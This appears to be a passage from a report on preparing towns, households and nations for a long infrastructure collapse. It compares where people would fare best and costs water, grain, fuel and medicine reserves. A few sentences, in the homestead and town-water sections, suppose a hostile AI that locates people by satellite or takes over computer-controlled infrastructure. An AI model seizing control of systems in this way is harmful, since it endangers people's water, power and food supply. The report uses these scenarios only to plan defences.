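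In the English towns of Bedford, Luton and Milton Keynes, gardens and allotments currently supply enough fruit and vegetables for about 30 days a year. A town would therefore have to change its farming to feed itself, and it would be most vulnerable during that change. The surrounding farms may produce only milk or animal feed, their owners may have contracts with distant companies, and their machines still need diesel.

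A town with food may also have to feed more people than it planned for. Suppose a town of 20,000 has enough land to feed 30,000, and a city of 500,000 lies 60 kilometres away. If 3% of the city's residents walk or drive to the town, its population rises to 35,000, which is 5,000 more than its land can feed. But turning everyone away could deprive the town of nurses or mechanics it badly needs. A town farther from the city would probably receive fewer people, but it would also be farther from the city's hospital.

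### A remote homestead

A remote homestead with spring water and firewood can do very well in a short outage, and a household a long drive from the shops has reason to keep plenty of food at home. *A questionnaire survey of healthcare access and dietary habits* found that 79% of respondents in Toyone, a remote Japanese village, bought more than a week's food at a time.

The same survey shows that rural people can rely heavily on outside food even when they grow some of their own. Of the 115 people who answered, 66 grew mainly vegetables, but only 16 grew rice and fruit. About 91% shopped outside the village, and two-thirds travelled more than an hour each way. A household that set out to feed itself would do better than these villagers, but it would need to grow a staple such as rice as well as vegetables.

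The history of St Kilda, a group of islands about 65 kilometres west of Scotland's Outer Hebrides, gives reasons to doubt that isolation brings safety. Its people lived for centuries on seabirds, sheep and small fields, with little outside help. Distance kept many infections away, but smallpox reached them in the 1720s and killed most of the population. In parts of the nineteenth century, more than half of the babies died of tetanus, until a minister introduced antiseptic midwifery. By 1930 only 36 people remained, too few to manage the boats and sheep, and they asked the British government to evacuate them.

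A single household has even less margin for injury. Suppose it has four adults, and each has a 10% chance of being too ill or injured to work during the harvest. The chance that at least one can't work is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and the household then loses at least a quarter of its labour. A town of 10,000 with the same rate of illness and injury would lose about a tenth of its workers, but it could move others to the fields and might have someone who could set a broken leg.

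Homesteads are also more likely than towns to lose essential skills, because fewer people have them. If only one person in a household can repair the pump, and that person has a 5% chance each year of dying or leaving, the household has a 23% chance of losing the skill within five years. A town with ten such people is very unlikely to lose them all in that time unless the same disaster strikes them together.

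Guarding a homestead also takes a large share of its labor. Keeping one person on watch at all times takes 24 hours of work a day, or six hours from each of the four adults. A town of 20,000 could keep 20 guards on duty with less than two minutes of work per resident a day. Remoteness may reduce the number of people who come looking for food, though it offers little protection from an AI with satellite images. Most of these weaknesses shrink if a dozen homesteads lie within walking distance of one another and share a nurse and a workshop, which effectively makes them a village.

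### An Old Order Amish settlement

The Old Order Amish are Christian communities in North America that restrict technology to protect their family and church life. They travel by horse and buggy and generally avoid electricity from the public grid. Their experience would help them most in a long infrastructure failure, because many already know how to work with horses, preserve food and repair simple tools. Their church districts, typically 20 to 30 families, also have a strong tradition of mutual help.

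The Amish are much less self-sufficient than their way of life suggests. Until the 1960s, most lived on small mixed farms with cows, chickens and a few beef cattle. According to Elizabethtown College's *Occupations*, their farms have since become more specialised, and farmers in most settlements use milking machines and bulk cooling tanks. If a dairy farm ran out of fuel for cooling, it would have to turn its milk into butter and cheese or lose it within days. The more traditional farmers milk by hand, but they ship the milk to cheese plants.

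Most Amish people no longer farm. Steve Nolt, a historian at Elizabethtown College, told The McDowell News for *Beyond the Barn* that farmers are very much a minority in the largest settlements, such as Lancaster County in Pennsylvania and Holmes County in Ohio. Many men work in carpentry and construction. The college reports that in some communities, fewer than 10% of households get their main income from farming. A carpenter's family may still have a large garden, but it probably buys much of its flour and animal feed.

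The shopping habits of Amish women give more direct evidence. In a study described in Elizabethtown College's conference programme, *Saturday, June 8*, a researcher drove 15 women from northern Lancaster County on five- or six-hour shopping trips for groceries, housewares, fabric and other supplies. Most of the shops had Amish owners, but some trips included large national chains. An Amish-owned shop is easier to reach by buggy, but its sugar, cloth and shoes may still come from distant factories.

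Amish farmers buy farm chemicals too. *Modern Amish Farming as Ecological Agriculture*, by Blake, Cardamone and colleagues, compared Amish farms in St Lawrence County, New York, with neighbouring farms. The Amish farms were smaller, more varied and less tied to the market, but they appeared to use no less fertiliser and pesticide than their neighbours, only different kinds.

Defence may be the settlements' weakest point, because the Amish reject violence on principle. Farming skill did not stop militias from taking the Somali farmers' grain. An Amish settlement would depend on its neighbours or a working police force for protection. It would also depend on its neighbours for medical care, since Amish children leave school after the eighth grade and few train as doctors or nurses.

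The Amish could help others more by teaching them than by feeding them. Penn State Extension's *Working with Plain Sect Growers* (2025) puts the number of Amish and conservative Mennonites at around 411,000, in 662 communities. That is fewer than one for every 800 Americans. A county near a settlement could ask now whether some of the settlement's members would teach others to train a horse or mend a harness.

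### Regions with little to lose

Countries that use little fertiliser, fuel or machinery would lose less of their harvest if these inputs disappeared, according to the yield model of Moersdorf and colleagues. But their yields are often low to begin with, so even a small loss can leave people short of food.

Suppose a family needs 800 kilograms of grain a year, grows 700 and buys 100. If its harvest falls by 10%, to 630 kilograms, it has to buy 170, which is 70% more than before. Its neighbours need extra grain in the same months, and traders have less to sell.

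Many low-input farming families already depend on markets in this way. *A mixed methods assessment of knowledge, attitudes and practices* found that most residents of one part of western Kenya could not live on their own crops. They ate their home-grown cereals first, then bought more from neighbouring counties. *Household food practices and implications for food security and child feeding* reports that households in Timor-Leste eat cassava, corn and taro from their gardens but get rice from shops. One participant said the family had no choice because it no longer grew rice.

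Rural Burkina Faso does better on staples. *Seasonal variability of women's dietary diversity and food supply* found that 71% of the starchy foods women ate came from the family farm. But they bought 85% of their meat and fish, and most of their onions and tomatoes. If trade stopped, these families might still get most of their calories but far less of other nutrients.

### How much food countries would still import

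Boyd and Wilson cite a count in which only 66 of 164 countries were self-sufficient in food. To estimate what the others might lose, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, built a network model of the tonnes of wheat, rice, maize and soybeans that countries sold to one another in 2022. They credited food to the country where it grew, so grain that passed through a Dutch port did not count as Dutch. They included only the largest quarter of trade flows.

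For a worldwide infrastructure loss, the model uses the yields that Moersdorf and colleagues predict for the period after fertiliser, pesticide and fuel stocks have run out. If a country's yield falls by 30%, the model cuts all of that country's exports by 30%. It also assumes that importers can't find new suppliers.

Imports after the failure = sum over suppliers of (usual imports from the supplier × (1 − the supplier's fall in yield))

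For example, a country might buy 600,000 tonnes of wheat from a supplier whose yield halves, and 400,000 from one whose yield falls by 10%. It would then receive 300,000 + 360,000 = 660,000 tonnes, a loss of 34%.

In the model, most countries would lose 20% to 30% of their wheat imports, but some in Africa and Europe would lose 40% to 60%. Rice losses are also typically 20% to 30%, and soybean losses 20% to 40%. The countries that could keep most of their harvest are rarely large exporters, so they could replace little of the missing grain.

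China, Türkiye, Indonesia and Egypt would lose some of the largest amounts of wheat by weight. Jehn and colleagues attribute this to their purchases from Russia and Central Asia, where yields would fall sharply. But they find that Russia would keep more of its wheat production than Central Europe or the United States, because its farmers rely less on fertiliser. The amount each country imports probably explains much of its loss, since a country that imports ten million tonnes loses 2.5 million if its imports fall by a quarter.

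Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that these losses are a minimum, because the model leaves out export bans. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls to 60 tonnes, in the model it still exports 18, leaving its own people with 42 of the 70 tonnes they need. Its government would face great pressure to stop all exports.

The model also assumes that ships, ports and lorries keep working. Jehn and colleagues suggest that people could fit ships with sails or run engines on gas made from wood, but that would take time. The percentages are therefore more useful for a later stage, when some transport has returned but farms still lack fertiliser.

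### An island nation

An island that exports food could feed itself without trade. In a study of refuges from nuclear winter, Boyd and Wilson first excluded islands that would produce less than 2,200 kilocalories per resident per day. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu would stay above that level even with the most severe cooling they considered.

For a cyberattack, the figures for ordinary food production are a better guide. Australia produces about 12,900 kilocalories a day per resident and New Zealand about 9,600, while the Philippines and Mauritius each produce about 2,400. If production halved, New Zealand would still produce more than twice what its people need, but the Philippines and Mauritius would produce only about 1,200 kilocalories a day per resident. Boyd and Wilson revised some of the study's results for the published version, but a small revision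 would not close this gap.

In a comparison of islands on 13 indicators, including energy, health security, political stability and military spending, Australia had the best average rank, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. Islands like these also have national governments and hospitals, and the sea slows the arrival of refugees and attackers.

Boyd and Wilson themselves raise the main objection, which is that New Zealand depends on imported fuel and parts. In a nuclear winter, the country could slide towards an eighteenth-century farming society as fuel ran out and parts that could not be replaced failed, even though it had plenty of food. They therefore disagree with the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not keep most of its technology and institutions. They concede that earlier research on island refuges, including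 their own, may have paid too little attention to trade.

New Zealand also imports nearly all its drugs, including insulin, so its surplus of milk and meat would not save someone with type 1 diabetes once the insulin ran out. It could trade food for medicine only if another country still had a working drug factory and a ship could make the voyage.

New Zealand closed its only oil refinery, at Marsden Point, in 2022. In July 2026 it opened a diesel reserve there, in two refurbished tanks that can hold about 93 million litres, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand activates strategic diesel reserve amid supply risks* (2026). The New Zealand Government's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026) puts the planned stock of around 90 million litres at roughly nine days of normal national use. The agreement for the reserve runs only until August 2027.

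Strict rationing would make the nine-day diesel reserve last much longer. On Boyd and Wilson's figures for potatoes, farm machinery uses about 1.8 litres of diesel a year to grow one person's food. For 5.3 million people, that is just under ten million litres a year. The reserve could therefore power the fieldwork for about nine harvests if the diesel stayed usable that long, which it probably wouldn't without treatment. This estimate leaves out fuel for the lorries and ferries that would carry the potatoes.

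### Why rankings disagree

Boyd and Wilson's results show how easily a ranking can change with its indicators. Among their top three islands, Australia is first for food, energy, military spending and health security, but last for infrastructure, social cohesion and social capital, where Iceland is first. Someone who gave the most weight to cooperation could therefore reverse the order using the same data.

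Some indicators also measure the wrong thing for an infrastructure collapse. Boyd and Wilson measure communication by the share of people on the internet, which would be of little use to a planner if the internet had failed. Australia scores 320% for energy self-sufficiency because it produces so much coal and gas, but it imports most of its petrol and diesel, and farmers need diesel to run their tractors.

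King and Jones (2021), in *An Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of 'Nodes of Persisting Complexity'*, looked for countries that might keep a complex society while the rest of the world lost theirs. They started with the 20 countries that did best on an index of vulnerability to climate change and readiness for it. They scored each country on a deliberately rough five-step scale for the number of people its land could support, its isolation, and its own energy and manufacturing. New Zealand, Iceland, the United Kingdom, Australia and Ireland did best, and New Zealand was the most promising.

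King and Jones assume that these countries could keep their grids partly working with parts made at home and manage without imported fertiliser and farm machinery. Those abilities are among the main things in doubt in an infrastructure collapse. The United Kingdom and Ireland are also among the few countries whose group of wheat trading partners would change completely in the trade model.

Scoring land only on its physical features produces a very different map. If each area gets points for a mild climate, potential crops, minerals and energy, nearby fresh water and few natural hazards, large areas of the eastern United States, Argentina's Pampas and the North China Plain score very well. Iceland scores badly because of its climate and poor cropland, and New Zealand has only a small high-scoring area. Such a map may show where survivors could rebuild over decades, but it leaves out hospitals,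 governments, neighbours and the number of people sharing the land, so it can't show who would survive the first winter.

### The five places on the same tests

The table describes a typical example of each place, and a real one may differ a good deal.

| Place | Food | Water | Health care | Cooperation | Defence | Outside dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense city | Large stocks at first, almost no local calories | Depends on pumps, with upper floors losing supply first | Best hospitals, with heavy needs for power and supplies | Many volunteers, but many people whom nobody knows | Police nearby, but many sites to guard | Nearly all food and fuel |
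| Mid-sized town among farms | Could grow enough after a difficult first year | Often has wells or a river, but needs pumps or carriers | Clinic or small hospital, few specialists | Small enough to list who needs help, but newcomers may strain it | Enough people for a guard rota | Fuel, medicine, parts and some seed |
| Remote homestead | Good stores, with little margin for a failed harvest | Often has its own spring or well | First aid | Close family, few neighbours | Few visitors, but too few people to keep watch | Medicine, tools and extra hands |
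| Amish settlement | Skilled growers, but many households buy food | Often has private wells, some with fuel-driven pumps | Relies on outside doctors and hospitals | Strong within the church, less certain beyond it | Members reject violence | Fuel, farm chemicals, cloth and medicine |
| Food-exporting island nation | Large surplus if farms and transport keep working | Varies by district | Full health system with imported drugs | National government can ration and coordinate | The sea slows arrivals, but patrols need fuel | Diesel, medicine and machine parts |

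Counting the good entries in each row would be misleading because a strength in one column doesn't make up for a gap in another. Two years of wheat won't help a homesteader with appendicitis, and a city with ten surgeons still needs food from elsewhere.

The best place also depends on the failure and the person. In a three-week regional outage, someone on dialysis would probably be safest near a large city hospital, while a healthy family with plenty of stored food might do about as well in a town as on a farm. If a national outage lasted for months, the family would have a better chance in a farming town than in the city, provided the town could manage its first harvest. In a year-long global loss, that town would be better off on an island with a food surplus than near a city of five million people short of food, but the dialysis patient would be in grave danger in any of these places.

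## Choose preparations by what they cover and cost

Most people can't move to a farming town or an island with spare food, so they have to prepare where they already live. They can compare options as different as a kitchen cupboard, a grain store and a bunker by their cost per person-day. A person-day is enough of something for one person for one day. For example, at three litres per person per day, 84 litres of water is 28 person-days, or a week for a family of four.

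The cheapest person-day isn't always the best purchase. A family with 60 days of rice and one day of water needs more water, even if rice is cheaper. The British prices in the calculations below are rough assumptions, so a town should replace them with real quotes.

### Official advice to households

Sweden asks more of households than the European Union does. *Basics of home preparedness*, from the Swedish civil defence agency MCF (formerly MSB), advises them to plan for at least a week of water, food, heating and communication. The European Commission has urged member states to make sure people can manage for at least 72 hours, according to Euronews (2025). In the United States, the Virginia Department of Health recommends food and water for "several days".

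The Virginia and Swedish lists are similar. Virginia suggests one gallon (3.8 litres) of water per person per day for drinking and sanitation, while the Swedish figure is three litres, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). Both include food that keeps without a fridge, a torch, a first aid kit and a radio that works without mains power. MSB's *If Crisis or War Comes* (2024), a brochure for Swedish households, adds a month of medication and strong plastic bags for toilets that won't flush. MCF's *Sju dagar* (2026) recommends 1,000 kronor (about £80) in cash per adult, cards from different networks and accounts at different banks.

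MCF says the 72-hour period came from US and Canadian authorities, and that the Swedish government chose a week in a 2020 defence decision. It can't say exactly what happens after a week, but expects society to have gathered its resources by then. That is reasonable for a short regional outage. In a months-long national outage, a week of household supplies would give the town time to organise rationing, after which households would depend on the town.

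### How many households follow it

Surveys that ask people whether they are prepared can greatly overstate their supplies. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) asked 10,791 adults whether they had enough bottled water for three days, defined as at least nine litres per person, and 37% said they did. It also asked how many litres they had. Their answers, divided by household size, showed that only 4% had enough for three days and 82% had less than one day's supply.

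British households had much more food. A quarter had at least a week of food that would keep in a cupboard, and 85% had at least three days' worth. But only 60% had three days of food they could eat without cooking, and 19% had a camping stove. Only 23% had a radio that ran on batteries, solar power or a crank.

Swedes also store more food than drink. In Livsmedelsverket's *Hemberedskap 2025* (2025), a survey of 8,108 people for the Swedish food agency, 61% said they had food for a week or more and 36% said they had drinks for a week. In a smaller survey for MSB's *Undersökning visar* (2025), 43% said they were prepared for at least a week. Both surveys relied on people's own estimates, so the true shares may be lower.

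In Denmark, 95% of people knew about the official advice but only 40% of households had the recommended supplies, according to DSK's *Under halvdelen af danskerne har taget ”prepping” til sig* (2025). DSK represents grocers, who gain when people stock up. The Dutch news agency ANP reported that less than a third of people across the EU had food and drinks in stock, and one in five had a battery radio.

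In a 2023 survey by FEMA, the US emergency management agency, 51% of adults believed they were prepared for a disaster and 48% had assembled or updated supplies, as Risk and Resilience Hub's *Are Americans Prepared for Disasters?* reports. Few Americans could last more than two weeks without water or power, according to the Pediatric Pandemic Network's *2024 National Preparedness Report*.

### Who can't afford it

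In the British survey, 29% of people said lack of money had kept them from preparing further, and 18% said they had no space. Livsmedelsverket found that tenants had the smallest stores of most kinds of food. Swedes also named high food prices and small flats as obstacles. NLIHC's *Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Households Are Less Prepared for Disasters* (2024) reports from FEMA's data that US households below the poverty line are less prepared than others.

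Publicity alone may widen the gap in preparedness. Research at Örebro University found that Swedish preparedness campaigns engaged mostly the people whom officials already expected to cope best. FEMA (2026) points out that a kit need not be expensive, because people can build it gradually from things they already own. For people who can't store a week of supplies, MCF suggests filling old bottles with water, buying a cheap radio and sharing expensive items with neighbours.

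A council could fill part of the gap itself by buying food for residents who can't afford extra. If that were 29% of a town of 20,000, a week of supermarket food for those 5,800 people at £2.50 a day would cost £17.50 each, or about £101,500 in total. Water containers would cost less, and residents could fill them from the tap when the power failed. If everyone stored 21 litres, they would take 420 cubic metres, or 14% of the 3,000 cubic metres in the town's towers and reservoirs, and that water could no longer leak from the mains.

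### What a household should buy first

The table lists supplies for two adults and two children, with the most urgent first. A family with a baby, a well or a serious illness would need a different order.

| Preparation | Failures it covers | What it buys | Cost and upkeep | Evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of essential medicine | Short outages and the start of longer ones | 30 person-days per patient | Often nothing extra; use the oldest first | Most pharmacies closed in New York's 2003 blackout | Some drugs need a fridge, and refills stop |
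| 84 litres of water | Short outages | 28 person-days | £10 to £25; refill twice a year | Well established, since people die within days without water | Leaks, frost and forgotten bottles |
| Warm bedding for one shared room | Any outage in cold weather | Warmth for four people | Many homes already have it | Hypothermia caused 161 of the 246 official deaths in Texas | Damp, or poisoning from fires lit indoors |
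| 17 kg of dry food, or the equivalent in tins | Short outages | 28 person-days | £70; eat and replace it | Clear benefit while shops are shut | Some of it needs water and fuel to cook |
| Battery or wind-up radio | Any, while a station is on air | News and instructions | £20; check it yearly | Mobile networks failed in New York in 2003 | Flat batteries or a silent station |
| Cash | The first days of any outage | About a week of essentials | £160, which the family can still spend | Useful when cards fail and shops stay open | Useless when shops are empty or shut |

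The total is about £275, and more than half of it is cash. Shops may stay open when card payments fail, as they could when payment systems broke down across much of Denmark in summer 2025 (*Droner får flere danskere til at preppe*). *Home preparedness*, a page on the Swedish government website Krisinformation.se, recommends food that cooks quickly and needs little water. A family that stores only rice and dried beans would use much of its water and fuel on cooking.

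### Keep a town's water running

A town can protect far more people with one generator than with thousands of bottles. Suppose it needs to raise 300 cubic metres of water a day, the 15-litre ration for 20,000 people, from a well 50 metres below the tank:

Electricity in kWh = cubic metres × metres lifted × 0.00272 ÷ pump efficiency

If the pump is 50% efficient, it needs about 82 kWh a day. A generator that produces 3 kWh per litre would burn 27 litres of diesel a day, or about 2,500 litres in 90 days, which is far less than one road tanker carries. The town would spend £39,000 over ten years: £25,000 on the generator and its connection, £4,000 on diesel and £1,000 a year on testing. That would provide 1.8 million person-days of water at about 2p each. Treatment and leaks would raise the cost, but the generator would still be one of the best purchases a town could make.

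Diesel for a backup pump has to be stored beside it before an outage starts. After the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye, the generators at phone masts could run for only three or four hours, and bad weather and conditions on the ground often delayed refuelling. Up to half of the masts failed, and some operators still had that many out of service on the second and third days, according to *Enhancing Resiliency of Integrated Space-Air-Ground-Sea Networks with Renewable Energies* (2024).

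A clinic needs much more fuel than the pump. If its generator burns ten litres an hour, it will use 7,200 litres in 30 days. The clinic could make the fuel last longer by heating and lighting only one ward. It would also need a spare generator in a long outage, because backup generators last around 3,000 hours of continuous use, or 125 days, and portable ones last 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

National figures can leave out these limits. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) estimates that existing US generators could produce about 56% of the country's electricity if they all ran at full capacity year-round. That would mean running for 8,760 hours, and many generators would wear out long before then, even with unlimited fuel.

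Staff also need to be able to run water and cooling equipment by hand. When hackers opened breakers at Ukrainian power companies in December 2015, engineers closed them by hand at the substations and restored power to about 225,000 customers within about six hours. A town can ask its water company to label the valves, print the instructions and let staff practise with the control network switched off. A warehouse needs a thermostat that works offline, since the shop staff whose freezers were hacked in 2026 couldn't change the temperature. These controls would also help if an AI had taken over the computers but couldn't turn a valve.

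### Casa Pueblo's solar power

Casa Pueblo is a community centre in Adjuntas, a mountain town of about 18,000 people in Puerto Rico. It already had solar panels when Hurricane Maria hit in 2017, so neighbours could charge phones and run medical equipment there while the grid was down. One building's panels couldn't power the town, and most homes in Adjuntas were dark for months, so Great Transition Stories' *Strengthening Disaster Resilience* exaggerates when it credits the centre with keeping the whole community lit.

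In 2023 Casa Pueblo and its partners opened a small local grid with about 700 panels and roughly 1,000 kWh of battery storage. It serves more than a dozen businesses around the town square. If all the residents shared the full batteries equally, each would get about 55 watt-hours, enough to charge three or four phones. The same charge could instead run almost 120 oxygen concentrators for a day at 350 watts each. The system therefore does much more good if someone has decided in advance who will use it.

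Most of the evidence for Casa Pueblo's benefits is testimony from people who used it. Comparing rates of illness or death with those in a similar town would provide stronger evidence. The benefits also depend on the Caribbean sun. In a British December, the same solar panels might produce a fifth as much electricity or less, when people most need heat and light.

### Electricity from cars and wood

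When diesel runs out, many towns could make engine fuel from their trees. Wood gasification, which heats wood with too little oxygen for it to burn completely, produces a mixture of carbon monoxide, hydrogen and methane that can fuel a petrol engine. Swedish drivers used this wood gas during the Second World War.

Williams, Croft and colleagues (2025), in *Wood Gasification in Catastrophes*, tested whether an ordinary car could generate electricity and chip its own wood after a global loss of infrastructure. They raised the back of a 2004 Ford Falcon, removed the rear wheels and connected one hub to a generator with a shaft. The car produced a steady 20 kW. They then connected the car to a woodchipper, which cut wet and dry wood into pieces small enough for a gasifier.

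The team calculated the energy return from the dry-wood test, in which the car burned 0.03 litres of petrol, or 0.96 megajoules (MJ), to make 0.7 kilograms of chips containing 7 MJ. They assumed that half of the chips' energy would end up in the gas, which gives a return of about 3.7 (3.5 ÷ 0.96). The experiment shows that a car can drive the machines, but the car ran on petrol in every test and nobody turned the chips into gas, so the claim that it can supply its own fuel still rests on this calculation.

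At 20 kW, one car could pump the town's daily water ration in about four hours. If the engine and generator turned a fifth of the wood gas's energy into electricity, this would take about 300 kilograms of chips a day. A petrol chipper would use nearly 13 litres of fuel to make them, about half what a diesel generator would need to pump the water directly. To save much fuel, the town would have to run the chipper on wood gas too, or split the wood by hand.

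The gas also has to be clean, because tar can clog an engine. Dutch John, who built a wood gas Volvo, told Low-tech Magazine (2010) that making the gas was "not that hard" but making it clean was "another thing". Leaking carbon monoxide can kill people working beside the engine. At the 120 hours a week that Williams and colleagues assume, the car would also need 18 to 26 oil changes a year at normal service intervals, each using about 6.5 litres.

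Williams and colleagues estimate that 13.2 million cars could supply enough electricity for water treatment worldwide, but that building the gasifiers would take about seven months. They assume that workers and parts could reach the places that needed them. A town that wanted wood gas sooner would have to build a gasifier beforehand and run it every year.

Wood can replace electricity or gas for heating much more simply. ALLFED, which partly funded the car study, is a charity that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. It lists a 2025 experiment in which researchers converted a household oven into a wood-burning stove. Any such stove needs a sound chimney and a carbon monoxide alarm.

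### The price of 90 days of grain

A person who eats 0.6 kilograms of dry staples a day gets about 2,000 kilocalories. The amount for a town of 20,000 is:

20,000 people × 0.6 kg × 90 days = 1,080,000 kg, or 1,080 tonnes

That much wheat would fill a shed 20 metres by 25 metres to a depth of 2.8 metres. The costs below are based on wheat at £250 a tonne, somewhat above British wholesale prices in 2025, and commercial storage at £15 a tonne each year. The town sells and replaces a third of the wheat every year, losing £30 on each tonne replaced.

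| Cost over ten years | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1,080 t × £250 | £270,000 |
| Storage | 1,080 t × £15 × 10 years | £162,000 |
| Replacing old wheat | 360 t × £30 × 10 years | £108,000 |
| Mills and handling equipment | Assumed | £50,000 |
| Total | | £590,000 |

This comes to £2.95 per resident a year, or 33p for each of the store's 1.8 million person-days. If the original wheat cost twice as much, the price would rise to 48p per person-day. The estimate leaves out interest on the money and the value of the wheat at the end of the ten years, which would probably be more than the interest.

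| Option | Person-days of food | Total cost | Cost per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town wheat store for ten years | 1,800,000 | £590,000 | £0.33 |
| A week of supermarket food for four | 28 | £70 | £2.50 |
| A month of ready-made emergency food for four | 120 | £960 | £8 |
| Bunker with a year of food for four | 1,460 | £90,000 | £62 |

The bunker figure is for a fairly cheap bunker. Vivos, an American company, has advertised leases on empty former army bunkers in South Dakota for about $55,000, or roughly £40,000. The table adds £50,000 for fitting it out, food and ten years of fees. Comparing a bunker only on food is a little unfair, because it also provides shelter and some protection from intruders. But the same money would buy and maintain more than a seventh of the town's grain store, enough to feed about 3,000 people for 90 days.

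Supermarket food is better value than the table shows, because the family eats it and replaces it during its normal shopping. But 90 days of dry staples for four people weigh 216 kilograms, which is a lot to keep in a small flat. So it makes sense for households to store the first week or two and for the town to store the rest.

Wheat grain is no use to people who can't grind or cook it. The town would need 12 tonnes of flour a day. If one person with a hand mill can make five kilograms an hour, that is 2,400 hours of work, or eight hours each for 300 people. An electric mill that used 20 kWh per tonne would need 240 kWh, which a 20 kW generator could supply in 12 hours. People could also boil the grain whole, but this takes more cooking fuel.

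Wheat is not a complete diet, so the town would also need some dried peas, oil and vitamins. It would need about 11 tonnes of rice too, for the 200 or so residents who are likely to have coeliac disease and can't eat wheat. Damp, insects or one dishonest manager could ruin the store, so two smaller sheds with separate keys might be worth the extra cost.

### Seed that is also food

A grain store can also serve as a source of seed if the town chooses a suitable variety and tests every year that the grain still sprouts. If yields fell by 48%, this town would need about 720 hectares of crops to feed the 16,530 people its gardens couldn't feed. Sowing that land with wheat at 150 kilograms per hectare would take 108 tonnes, a tenth of the store.

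Planting those 108 tonnes could produce most of a year's food for 16,530 people, or about six million person-days, if residents had the tools, land and weather for a good harvest. The same grain eaten as bread would feed the whole town for nine days. The council should therefore set the seed aside before rationing begins, because it will be very hard to protect once people are hungry.

The town would need 360 people with sickles to harvest 720 hectares in 20 days, if each person reaped a tenth of a hectare a day. The sickles would cost perhaps £20 each, or £7,200 in total. People would also need to practise with them, and a few volunteers could do that each summer on a local farm.

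### Rank the town's options

The table puts preparations that keep people alive in the first days ahead of those that help only later. Costs are for ten years in a town of 20,000.

| Preparation | Failures it covers | What it buys | Cost | Evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-risk list and yearly drill | Any, especially in the first days | A visit to 900 people | £50,000 | Chicago checked on older people in its 1999 heat wave and had fewer deaths than in 1995 | Old addresses or tired volunteers |
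| Manual control of water and cooling | Any, including partial control by a hostile AI | Equipment that staff can still use | £50,000 | Ukrainian engineers restored power by hand in 2015 | Trained staff leave |
| Generator and diesel for the water pump | Short and national outages | 1.8 million person-days of water | £39,000 | Proven technology, but the phone masts in Türkiye ran out of fuel | Engine won't start, or fuel goes stale |
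| Diesel for the clinic | Short outages and the start of longer ones | 30 days of power | £20,000 | Hospitals use generators routinely | Water or drugs run out first |
| Radios at ten sites | Any | Messages without phones | £15,000 | Volunteers relayed messages in Puerto Rico in 2017 | No trained operators, or relay masts lose power |
| Grain store | National outages and the start of global loss | 1.8 million person-days of food | £590,000 | Rationed stocks have fed cities, though seldom town by town | Damp, theft or no working mill |
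| Seed and tools | Year-long global loss | Up to six million person-days after harvest | £10,000, plus wheat from the store | Farming history and yield models | Dead seed or unskilled workers |
| Solar power for one public building | Any | Phone charging and a few medical devices | £60,000 | Casa Pueblo | Dark winters or a broken inverter |
| Wood gas generator | Long national outages and global loss | Some pumping after diesel runs out | £10,000 | Wartime use and a petrol-powered test | Tar, lack of oil or poisonous gas |

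The first five preparations cost £174,000 together, or 87p per resident a year. A poor town could buy only those and be ready for most short outages. Grain costs more than everything else in the table combined, but without it the town would be poorly prepared for a national outage lasting months.

Councils may find volunteers for drills more easily than they expect. In *Aware, not yet prepared*, a survey by EENA, an association that works on European emergency services, 73% of people said they would like to take part in training, drills or awareness campaigns. Saying yes to a survey takes less effort than attending a drill, so a council should try one small drill before it plans around that figure.

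### National reserves in Finland and Switzerland

Governments can keep larger reserves than any town could manage alone. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency holds stocks for the state, and Finnish law also makes some companies hold their own. The country aims to store enough grain for about nine months of normal consumption and enough imported fuel for about five. Switzerland makes private importers and producers hold most of its reserves. They keep about three to four months of basic foods and four and a half months of petrol, diesel and heating oil. These companies keep the goods fresh by selling from the stocks and replacing what they sell.

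Finland's nine months of grain would last 100 days if people had almost nothing else and ate 0.6 kilograms a day. Finns normally eat roughly 80 kilograms of grain products each a year, along with potatoes, meat, milk and other foods, so nine months of grain is 60 kilograms per person. A government can make five months of normal fuel supply last much longer by banning most driving.

| National reserve, in order | Failures it covers | What it buys | Cost and upkeep | Evidence | How it fails |
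|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel for pumps, farms and lorries | National outages and the first season of global loss | Water, harvests and deliveries | Tanks, and regular replacement of old fuel | Switzerland released fuel in 2018 when low water on the Rhine delayed barges | Depots can't pump it without power |
| Medicines | National outages | Months of treatment | Expensive drugs need frequent replacement | Countries use these stocks in ordinary shortages | Cold storage fails |
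| Grain | National outages and the start of global loss | About 100 person-days per resident at Finland's level | £15 of wheat per resident, plus about 90p a year for storage | Rationing has prevented famine where states had food | Nobody can move, mill or share it fairly |

Medicine ranks above grain because a town can buy its own wheat but can't make insulin. Finland requires companies to hold three, six or ten months' supply of many important drugs, depending on the drug. Switzerland has also added rapeseed for planting to its reserves, which would help farmers grow oil crops if seed imports stopped.

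Most of these reserves have met shortages in countries with working phones, roads and banks. In an infrastructure collapse, the records of what is stored where might be unavailable, and the grain might be 300 kilometres from the people who need it. A government could reduce these risks by printing the records every month and spreading the stocks among more towns. The European Commission presented an EU stockpiling strategy in July 2025, but larger reserves won't help a remote district unless someone also plans how to get the food there.

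### A few hundred pounds or a farm

Some people who expect serious disruption from AI recommend spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on preparation, then going back to preventing the disaster. They prefer cheap preparations that help in many emergencies. The household list above fits this advice because it costs about £275 and would also help in a storm.

Survivalists think this is far too little, because stored food runs out, official advice assumes that help will come, and nobody can learn to farm in the week after the shops close. They recommend full independence, with a remote home, a spring, land and enough skill to live off it. They are right that a week of supplies would be almost nothing if infrastructure failed worldwide for a year.

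But independence is very expensive and seldom complete. Suppose a couple with two children gives up £15,000 a year in income to live on a remote farm. Over ten years they lose £150,000, even if they sell the farm for what they paid. The same money would buy and maintain a quarter of the town's grain store, enough to feed 5,000 people for 90 days. The family would also still be short of medicine, spare parts and helpers, as remote homesteads usually are.

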